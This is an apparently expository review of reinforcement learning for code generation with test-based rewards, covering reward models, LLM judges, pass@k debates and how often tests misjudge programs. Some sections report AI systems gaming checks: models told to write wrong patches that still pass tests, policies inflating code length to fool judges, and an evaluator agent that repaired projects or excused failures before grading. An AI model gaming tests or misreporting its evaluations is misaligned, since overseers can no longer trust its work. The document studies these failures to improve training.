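When Zhu and colleagues replaced the tests with the reward model, they added two safeguards. An answer whose code can't be extracted or parsed gets 0, and a transformation keeps every other score above 0. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, all graded by running the programs.

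| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler also beat test rewards on two other training sets with automatically generated problems and tests. Across both models and all three sets, it led by 0.6 to 4.2 points. It can also use problems that have no tests. Adding 20,000 such problems to the original 24,000 raised the 8B model's average from 38.56 to 39.60.

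This result is compatible with DeepSeek's experience. CodeScaler still depends on tests for its labels. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of the reward model on programs labelled by automatically generated tests. The code model trained with that version scored 11.58 on Codeforces problems, compared with 15.95 when the reward model's labels came from the contest tests. The reward model also gives a finer score than the tests do. If all eight attempts fail, the tests give them the same reward, while the reward model can still give higher scores to those that resemble passing programs. Zhu and colleagues credit their gains to this denser signal.

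CodeScaler was also trained on programs much like those it later scored. One of the same base models had written them while being trained on the same kind of problems. SkyworkRM had no such training. On the larger set of 44,000 problems, training with SkyworkRM collapsed as answers became extremely long, and training with AceCodeRM made the code model steadily worse. Most reward models in the comparison therefore failed, much as DeepSeek would have expected.

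A fixed reward model may become less useful as training continues. In training records from the 8B model, CodeScaler scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. That is good, but it leaves many errors for a model to exploit, and the figure probably overstates CodeScaler's accuracy because its training data came from records of the same kind. DeepSeek's warning was about large-scale training, while Zhu and colleagues used models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and a fixed reward model, so their experiments don't show whether the lead would last through a much longer run. If the lead shrank, one could collect new programs, run the tests on them and retrain the reward model, but DeepSeek wanted to avoid that extra work.

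Zhu and colleagues also tried partial credit when labelling the pairs, counting any program that passed more than 70% of its tests as good. The code model's average fell slightly, from 38.56 to 37.94. Its scores rose on two sets of contest problems, CodeContests and Codeforces, but fell slightly on LiveCodeBench and by almost five points on Austin and colleagues' set of simple tasks. Strict labels look like a slightly better default.

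### Security, speed and maintainability

Programs can pass every test and still be insecure, slow or hard to maintain. The reward can include a score for each of these qualities, but a weighted sum can rank programs oddly. Sijwali and Saha give a weight of 0.6 to their functional score and 0.4 to security, which they measure with Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns. The program that prints "hello" has a functional score of 0.6 and a security score of 1, so its reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. A program that passes every test but has a security score of 0 gets a reward of only 0.6.

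The security score also had no effect on their comparison, because Bandit flagged none of the programs they evaluated. If every attempt gets the same security score, subtracting the baseline removes it. A security reward needs tasks where the model sometimes writes insecure code.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends basing the reward on execution wherever the code can be run. Preferences about other qualities should count, where possible, only after a program has passed. For example, the reward could be 0 for a program that fails and 1 plus a quality score for one that passes. A program that only prints "hello" would fail and earn 0, however secure it is. The drawback is that the quality score can't help with tasks the model never solves.

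Speed is easier to test, because a slow program exceeds the time limit if the input is large enough. A program that finds duplicates by comparing every pair of entries does a hundred times as much work when the list is ten times longer. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used input size to vary how strictly the reward enforces speed. They trained separate copies of a model on contest problems, and each copy had to pass only the tests below a certain input size. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest used every test.

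On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, stricter rewards led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory, but more that gave wrong answers or crashed. The share of problems solved hardly changed. This is probably because fast algorithms are harder to write correctly than slow ones, so a model near the limit of its ability makes more errors when it attempts them. A 32-billion-parameter model showed this pattern only on hard problems, while a 7-billion-parameter model also showed it on medium ones.

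Zheng and colleagues also found a way to get faster programs without more training. They subtracted the loosely trained model's parameters from the strictly trained model's and added the difference to the strictly trained model. The new model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average as the strictly trained model's on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, and 1.30 times as fast on those where the strictly trained model's program took more than a second. Adding a much larger multiple of the difference made the model run out of tokens before it finished its answers.

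Maintainability has no test as clear as a time limit. Pylint's score accounts for some problems, such as unused variables and overly complex code, but Pylint can't detect when a patch hides a bug's symptoms instead of fixing the cause. Both kinds of patch pass the tests, so a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists this as an open problem.

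### Judging a web page

Ordinary tests can't check how a web page looks. A page can load without errors and still have overlapping text or a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen Team therefore had language models grade pages against checklists, using the source code and screenshots. The checklists for 671 tasks had 25.9 items on average. About 38% of the items covered whether the page's functions worked, and 13% covered its visual design.

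The two judge models ranked eight code models in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.905. But when comparing two individual pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Errors on single pages average out in an overall ranking such as a leaderboard. Reinforcement learning compares individual attempts at the same task, so the lower figures matter more there.

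Judges that looked at code and still images were also easy to exploit. During training, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The Qwen Team's interactive judge instead tests the page in a real browser. A language model writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and software carries them out and records what happens. A judge model then grades the recording and the code against the checklist.

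All the actions are written in advance, because an agent that decides each click after seeing the last result would use more compute and could compound its errors. As a reward in reinforcement learning, the interactive judge led to higher test scores than the static ones, and code length stayed stable. The team also used it to choose the best of four attempts for fine-tuning an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The paper doesn't compare this with fine-tuning on randomly chosen attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

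### Learning from users' replies

Users know better than any test suite what they wanted, but they seldom give scores. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users mostly move on to the next request.

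About 57% of the complaints concerned errors in carrying out the work, and 21% concerned misunderstandings of the request, which even good tests can miss.

The team used the labels to train on the recorded sessions, not as rewards for new attempts. Three methods used the same data:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning** raises the probability of everything the assistant wrote, whether or not the user liked it.
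- **Reweighted fine-tuning** gives a weight of 1.2 to approved parts, 1.0 to neutral ones and 0.8 to rejected ones.
- **Span-KTO** raises the probability of approved parts and lowers that of rejected ones, compared with a frozen copy of the model.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects, ordinary fine-tuning scored 54.2%, reweighting added one point, and Span-KTO reached 59.8%. On an internal benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning scored 14.8% and Span-KTO scored 28.1%. As in the comparisons of RFT with GRPO, using failures to push the model away from mistakes worked better than imitation alone.

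Leaving out the rejected parts completely lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while the mild weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. A rejected answer can contain a lot of good work, such as finding the right file before making the wrong change, but the label applies to the whole answer.

### Sending an agent to inspect the work

Some tasks require building an entire software project from a written description. Testing every feature could take hundreds of tests, and different designs can fail in different places. For these tasks, the Qwen Team uses an agent as the evaluator. It turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests on the finished project, and gives an overall score.

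The evaluator was unreliable at first. It often read the code without running it, and when it did run tests, it sometimes repaired the project before grading it or excused failures. The team added instructions against these habits and measured how often the evaluator chose the best of up to four projects. Accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions of the instructions, then fell to 59.6% when a fifth version added more rules. With the fourth version, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four models tried, at 70.4%.

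In this measurement, the best project is the one that does best on the original project's test suite. This is a sensible check on the evaluator, but it can't show whether the evaluator notices problems that the tests miss, which is the main reason for using an evaluator.

The team then used the evaluator to select training data for Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which scored 11.41 on a project-building benchmark before training:

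| Training data | Sessions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| Everything, without the evaluator | 19,050 | 24.75 |

For the same amount of data, selection improved results by about two points, but keeping all the data did better, though it required more training. For reinforcement learning, an evaluator would also have to rank attempts at the same task consistently and give them different scores. If it gave nearly every project the same low score, the model would learn almost nothing, even if every score were deserved.

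## How much do models gain, and do they learn anything new?

In recent studies, training on test results has typically raised a model's first-attempt success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, and in one case by more than 20. Some researchers think the model mostly becomes more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes, while others think it can also learn to solve tasks it could not solve before. There is evidence for both, but for writing code the gain in reliability is much better documented.

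### Gains over the starting model

The fairest way to measure the gain is to compare a model after reinforcement learning with the same model just before it, preferably after SFT. Zhu and colleagues did this for contest problems with Qwen2.5-32B. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) trained two agents from Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B to work on software projects. One fixes bugs, and the other tries to write a fail-to-pass test from a bug report. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) trained a small model to repair insecure scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows, using a reward based on a static analyser instead of tests.

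| Study | Starting model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B after SFT | LiveCodeBench V5, 167 problems | 59.4% | 69.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B after SFT | New LeetCode contests, 32 problems | 57.8% | 65.3% |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B as released | Fixing bugs, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B after SFT | Writing a test for a bug | 39.6% | 62.2% |
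| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B after SFT | Repairing PowerShell scripts | 77.6% | 86.6% |

Small models can improve too. *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Skopin and Kotelnikov, 2026) describes training models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters on MBPP, Austin and colleagues' set of simple Python tasks. With a reward that combined unit tests and a style checker, pass@1 rose by up to 13 points. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 4.2 points on four benchmarks for Qwen3-4B.

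Training on test results doesn't always improve a model. When Zhu and colleagues trained their SFT model on all 175 problems from one LiveCodeBench release, without selecting the hard ones, its success rate on the LeetCode contests fell from 57.8% to 29.6%. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RLVR clearly beat SFT in mathematics but not in code. On HumanEval, the two methods had similar pass@1 scores, and SFT's lead grew with more attempts.

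### What the comparisons hold equal

None of the comparisons in the table holds both data and compute equal. Zhang and colleagues come closest to equal data, because they took their 2,437 reinforcement learning examples from the data they had already used for SFT. But reinforcement learning took 96 hours on one GPU, on top of 68 hours of SFT. An 8-billion-parameter model they trained with SFT alone reached 87.8%, so reinforcement learning helped the small model about as much as making it nearly five times larger. The analyser can confirm that a script no longer breaks the security rules, but not that the script still works.

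For the test-writing agent, Tao and colleagues began with SFT on 5,000 sessions from a stronger model. Doubling the number of sessions added nothing, while reinforcement learning added 22.6 points, so more SFT on similar sessions would probably not have matched that gain. But the reinforcement learning reward checked each test against the reference fix and up to eight other patches known to be right or wrong, whereas the team selected the SFT sessions without checking their tests against the fix. Some demonstrations may therefore have been wrong, and SFT on checked sessions might have done better.

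Zhu and colleagues didn't report results from continued SFT on the problems they used for reinforcement learning. Chaudhry's comparison of RFT with GRPO is better controlled, but it used integer puzzles.

The test sets also limit what we can conclude. On 32 LeetCode problems, a gain of 7.5 points is between two and three problems. The LiveCodeBench gains are more reliable because those sets are five times larger, but Zhu and colleagues' second stage of reinforcement learning used problems from one of them, V6. The score on V6 rose by 15.4 points, compared with about 10 points on two sets that the model hadn't trained on. Perhaps a third of the V6 gain came from training on the test problems.

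Pretraining can cause a similar problem because HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. If a model has memorised a solution but recalls it only occasionally, a test reward can make it recall the solution every time without improving its programming. Weak tests can also inflate scores. As Ruan and colleagues strengthened the tests in their dataset, measured pass@1 fell from 43.8% to 31.2%, a bigger change than most of the training gains above.

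### The claim that base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR, as researchers then practised it, taught models nothing fundamentally new. They gave trained models and their starting models between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with more attempts the starting models caught up and then overtook them. The likelihood-trained Karel model had likewise stayed ahead when it could submit 50 programs.

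Yue and colleagues tested two open models, CodeR1 and DeepCoder-14B, on code. CodeR1 is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 contest problems. DeepCoder-14B started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Both starting models had already been through SFT, so "base model" here doesn't mean a model fresh from pretraining. The results followed the same pattern as in mathematics. Of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems listed, CodeR1's starting model solved 23 and CodeR1 solved 20. CodeR1 solved one problem that the starting model hadn't and failed four that it had.

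They also followed a single training run in mathematics. The results on held-out problems were:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training on test results is still quite useful even if Yue and colleagues are right. A model that solved on its first attempt every problem its starting model could solve in 256 attempts would score 69%, more than twice the trained model's score.

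Their other evidence is weaker. They found that the starting model gave the trained model's answers a fairly high average probability per token, which suggests that it could have written them. But they checked this on only two problems, and an answer with thousands of tokens can still have a tiny probability as a whole. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal workings of models doing arithmetic and came to a similar conclusion. RLVR changed which answers the models gave, but not how they represented reasoning errors.

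### How pass@1 can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a model passes an easier task 20% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After training, it passes the easier task 90% of the time and never passes the harder one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task, pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Harder task, pass@1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Easier task, pass@100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
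| Harder task, pass@100 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The pass@100 of 0.87 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰. Training makes the model much more useful to someone who takes its first answer, but less useful to someone who can run 100 programs through a good test suite. On average, the original model is already slightly ahead at nine attempts.

A model can lose the ability to solve the harder task during training because its attempts rarely succeed. All attempts in a group of eight fail 85% of the time, so GRPO usually learns nothing from the task. Updates from easier tasks change the same parameters and may push the model towards approaches that don't work on the harder one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) says the losses occur on borderline tasks like this one, and argues that training can commit the model to a wrong approach before the rare correct one appears in the samples.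 The model has little coverage to lose on tasks it never solved.

Researchers call this concentration of probability on solutions the model already finds easily *sharpening*. Less random output explains only part of the trained model's shortfall. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, it solved slightly more problems with many attempts, but still fewer than the starting model.

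### Objectives that preserve variety

If sharpening comes from rewarding only the average attempt, trainers can reward the best of several attempts instead. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, work out what this does when training also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They show that maximising pass@k leads to the same ideal model as ordinary training in which the reward for passing each task is multiplied by

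k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹,

where p is the ideal model's pass rate on that task. For k = 4, the multiplier is 3.8 at a pass rate of 2% but only 0.004 at 90%, so there's almost no pressure to perfect a task the model already handles well. MaxRL similarly shifts weight towards hard tasks.

We can apply their equations to the two tasks in the example, with a penalty strength β of 0.5:

| | Starting model | Ideal model for pass@1 | Ideal model for pass@4 |
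|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, pass rate | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Harder task, pass rate | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Average pass@4 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Training for pass@4 instead of pass@1 gives a slightly lower pass@1 and a much higher pass@4. But even the ideal model for pass@1 gets better at the harder task. These results come from equations in which training can adjust each task separately and never misses a rare success. So if a task's pass rate falls from 0.02 to 0 in a real run, the cause is limited sampling or interference between tasks, not the pass@1 objective.

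Matrenok and colleagues sample a fixed set of answers from the starting model once, use them to estimate how hard each task is, and apply the multiplier to adjust the rewards for that difficulty. Training then needs as little as one new attempt per task at each step. In mathematics, this matched a dedicated pass@k method that needs at least k attempts.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on LeetCode problems and tested it on the hard problems in a later LiveCodeBench release. Ordinary training usually produced the largest gain with one attempt, but the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training for the best of two or four attempts produced a slightly smaller gain with one attempt but kept a larger lead over the starting model with many attempts. Both the reward and the score were based on the share of tests passed, so a better score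 doesn't necessarily mean that the model solved more problems.

### Tasks the starting model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to solve tasks that the starting model had never solved in repeated attempts. A pass-or-fail reward gives a model nothing to learn from if every attempt fails, so training began with partial credit for each test passed and switched to a pass-or-fail reward once the model began to make progress. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts passed. Then the success rate jumped, and pass@k ended up almost 100 points above the starting model's.

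If the researchers had stopped after 400 steps, they would have concluded that the model couldn't learn these tasks. But longer training doesn't help by itself, since coverage was still shrinking at step 450 in the mathematics run that Yue and colleagues followed. The tasks in the successful run belonged to one family and shared a key strategy, and partial credit had given the model a start. Both probably made the strategy easier to discover than it would be in a mixed collection of problems.

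*AuXSpec* (2026) found that the gain from reinforcement learning persisted with many attempts per problem. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write executable specifications, which are short programs that check whether another program's output is right. With 256 attempts at each of 300 held-out problems, the model solved 96.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% after SFT alone. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model never solved and failed on only one that the SFT model had solved.

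The trained model may have solved some of those 33 problems only rarely. But its pass@8 was 88.2%, higher than the SFT model's pass@256, so with eight attempts it must solve at least a quarter of the 33 problems on average. Its lead over the SFT model narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the starting model hadn't solved in 256 attempts, including some on a held-out benchmark, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. When it was trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the starting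 model's on difficult benchmarks. The paper agrees with Yue and colleagues about the net loss but not about its meaning, since the model was learning to solve some problems while forgetting how to solve others.

### Is pass@k a measure of ability?

A language model gives almost every program some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would solve any task. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a few hundred attempts is a realistic number. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts we allow the starting model. If training raises a pass rate from one in a million to 90%, most users would call that a new ability.

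Weak tests make large-k comparisons less reliable. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing, but a wrong program doesn't have to be a guess, as the median function showed. If 1% of a model's programs for a problem are wrong but pass the tests, 256 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one. A starting model with more varied output could get more of these false passes, which would exaggerate its coverage.

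The distinction between reliability and ability is especially blurred for agents, because a model that can do every step of a task may still almost never complete the whole task. Suppose a repair takes ten steps, an error at any step ruins it, and the model gets each step right half the time. The repair then succeeds about once in 1,000 sessions. If the model got each step right 95% of the time, the repair would succeed in about 60% of sessions.

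### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If training only improves reliability, nearly all the tasks that the trained model solves should be ones the starting model also solves with enough attempts. If training adds abilities, there should be new tasks that the trained model solves often and the starting model practically never solves. A convincing experiment would need:

- **Thousands of attempts by the starting model.** If it fails 256 times in a row, its pass rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 failures, the limit is about 0.03%.
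- **Results for each task.** An overall score can't distinguish a model that learned nothing from one that learned ten tasks and forgot ten others.
- **Held-out tasks.** During training, the model may stumble on a rare solution to a practice task and then repeat it. Success on new tasks would show that it had learned something more general.
- **Thorough tests, with some of the passing programs read by hand.** Otherwise, wrong programs could account for either model's successes.
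- **A starting model that knows the required format.** If it fails because it puts its code in the wrong place, a small amount of SFT might close the gap.

*AuXSpec* meets several of these conditions, since it used held-out problems, compared individual results and started from an SFT model, but it stopped at 256 attempts. The results in Yue and colleagues' paper fit the reliability reading well for the open code models of early 2025, but they don't prove that test rewards can't do more.

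### Where the first passing programs come from

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If one program in a million passes, a trainer who samples groups of eight will need about 125,000 groups, on average, to find the first passing program. Pretraining makes success far more common, and SFT can raise the rate further by showing the model what a solution looks like and what format to use.

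Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-1.7B, with the same data and reward that later worked after SFT. The average reward soon collapsed to the penalty for badly formatted answers and stayed there. When they added an example of the format to the prompt, the model sometimes copied the example word for word. They stopped the run early. Tao and colleagues had similar trouble with the test-writing agent. Without SFT, its reward stayed low and erratic, probably because most of its submissions were invalid or all earned zero.

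*Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* reported similar failures in 2018, when a leading reinforcement learning method was extremely unstable at writing programs. *Scheduled Partial Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* argues that pass-or-fail rewards are still often too sparse for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. But Skopin and Kotelnikov got gains with even smaller models, which suggests that size matters less than how often the model can already solve the training tasks. MBPP tasks are short and simple, so even a small model is likely to pass some of them.

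Training doesn't always improve a model's success rate on problems it occasionally solves. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on four contest problems. Within 60 steps, its success rate on two of them rose from about 20% to about 80%. On another, it stayed at 12.5%, or one attempt in eight, throughout training.

The choice of SFT data can matter more after reinforcement learning than before it. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the test-writing agent, one on GPT-5.6-sol's sessions without the model's reasoning and the other on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sessions with the reasoning.

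| SFT data | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, without reasoning | 35.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 39.6% | 62.2% |

GPT-5.6-sol is the better test writer of the two teachers, so a stronger teacher doesn't necessarily give a model a better start. Seeing the reasoning may have helped the second agent learn how to explore, but the teachers also differed in other ways. Each result comes from a single run.

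Likelihood training can also expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. The trained version solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts, a consistent gain that their reinforcement-trained models did not show. This method needs a teacher that can already solve the problems, and R1 learned much of its reasoning through verifiable rewards.

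## How often do tests misjudge programs, and does that harm training?

Tests pass some wrong programs and fail some correct ones. In audits of sessions collected for training coding agents, between 2% and 7% of the patches checked were wrong but had passed their tests. In one popular benchmark, about 30% of the tasks were broken, mostly in ways that make correct work fail. The harm to training seems to depend less on the error rate than on whether a model can use a single habit to earn undeserved rewards on many tasks. In a controlled experiment, small models trained with the weak tests of a real dataset lost almost no ability.

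### Why passing tests can't prove a program correct

The averaging function has three tests, on the lists [2, 4, 6], [5] and [1, 2]. This wrong program passes all of them:

```
def average(numbers):
    return (numbers[0] + numbers[-1]) / 2
```

This program averages the first and last numbers and ignores the rest. That happens to give the right answers on the three test lists, but for [1, 2, 9] it returns 5 instead of 4. It is simply wrong, whereas the median program arguably computes a kind of average.

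A fourth test on [1, 2, 9] would catch both programs, but a program that averages only the first hundred numbers would still pass. However many tests a developer adds, a program can work on lists up to the longest one tested and fail on longer ones. A developer can test every input only if the function has few possible inputs, such as the days of the week.

Analysing a program's text instead of running it doesn't solve the problem in general. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it does what it should. A proof can settle the question for a particular program. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to write a statement that captures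 the task.

Real test suites have gaps large enough to change benchmark results. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured pass@k by up to 28.9%.

### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much incorrect code passes the tests for 49 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two Python projects. The audit first appeared in June 2026, and a November revision corrected its main figures.

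For each task, Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, received the issue report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It had to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Its patches passed on 14 tasks, but on three of them only by using the real fix, which shows no fault in the tests. For the other 11, another model wrote scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the gold patch. On all 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

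| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch behaves differently | The same, counting only inputs the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. The figures also come from models that Rajan told to cheat. They show how easily wrong patches can pass the tests, but ordinary attempts may rarely produce such patches.

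Rajan also checked whether weak tests raise benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because models can pass these tasks at all, honestly or not. A modest effect of the weak tests remained when the three attacker runs were combined.

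To find out how often wrong patches enter training, Rajan turned to 5,016 sessions that the SWE-smith project had released. Its developers had used them to fine-tune an agent called SWE-agent-LM-32B, and had kept only sessions whose patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches, one per task, all of them worded differently from the reference fix:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input.
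- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5.

The 19.4% counts every patch that gave a different result when the code was run, even if that result was just as good. Of these 169 patches, the judge considered 60 wrong and 91 harmless, because the 91 differed only in matters such as ordering, formatting or random draws. It left 18 undecided. The 19.4% is therefore an upper limit on the wrong fixes that these inputs could reveal, while the lower figure is an estimate that depends on the judge. No person labelled any of these cases, but a second model that did not see the first one's verdicts agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 more patches wrong. This gives a range from 6.4%, counting patches both models called wrong, to 10.5%, counting those that either did.

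Some of the wrong fixes look like oversights. One patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load. Another dropped a security check from a login service. The reference fix can also be at fault. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue report more closely than the reference did.

With the same procedure, Rajan found lower rates of wrong fixes elsewhere: 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym, another training set, and 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The difference between how often tests can be cheated and how often models' passing patches are wrong is clearest on the DeepSWE benchmark. One attempt at cheating per setting showed that 9 of its 112 tasks (8%) could be cheated, but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models (0.9%) turned out to be wrong. These rates are all lower bounds because the inputs that Rajan's models chose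 can miss a bug.

### Correct patches that fail

A correct program that fails its tests gets the same zero reward as a broken one, and training makes the model less likely to write it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

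The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a particular implementation. One task from the pylint project is to show type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote but the description never mentions. The tests crash on a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library sympy fixed three separate problems in one function. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.

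These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are also faulty.

Tests of this kind bring program aliasing back into the reward, as PPOCoder's similarity scores did. A model can still pass them if it remembers the reference. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. Rewarding a model for passing such tests would teach it to recall or guess unstated details.

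OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings confirmed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, a panel of five engineers per task identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

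Most of the faults make correct work fail, because the tests are too strict or the descriptions omit requirements or mislead. In the remaining category, the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%, so false positives may be harder to notice.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests for code err mainly by accepting wrong programs, whereas answer checkers for mathematics err mainly by rejecting right answers. The audits of repository tasks don't support such a simple division, and they can't show which error is more common because of how they chose their samples. OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that a model had failed, which favours finding false negatives, while Rajan's began with patches that had passed, which can reveal only false positives.

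### Random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a verifier makes its errors at random. It passes a wrong program with probability a, and fails a correct one with probability b. The average reward is then a for a wrong program and 1 − b for a correct one, and the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a wrong program earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8, so J, the difference, is 0.7. Subtracting the baseline removes the part of the reward that both kinds of program receive. On average, the gradient then points in the same direction as it would with error-free tests, but is 70% as large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size again but not the basic result. Training slows down as J approaches zero, teaches the model nothing at zero, and makes it worse below zero.

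Experiments broadly agree, although slower learning lowers the final score when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi report results from Rad and co-authors, who trained a model on code with J at 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with a clean reward, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and reversed the test results of every program in some groups. With no results reversed, the average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The score stayed within one point of this when they reversed up to 20% of groups, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Other papers cite an earlier version of this work as showing that training tolerates up to 15% of groups being reversed. The current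 version sets no threshold, which is reasonable because the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than training with no reversals to 1.8 points better.

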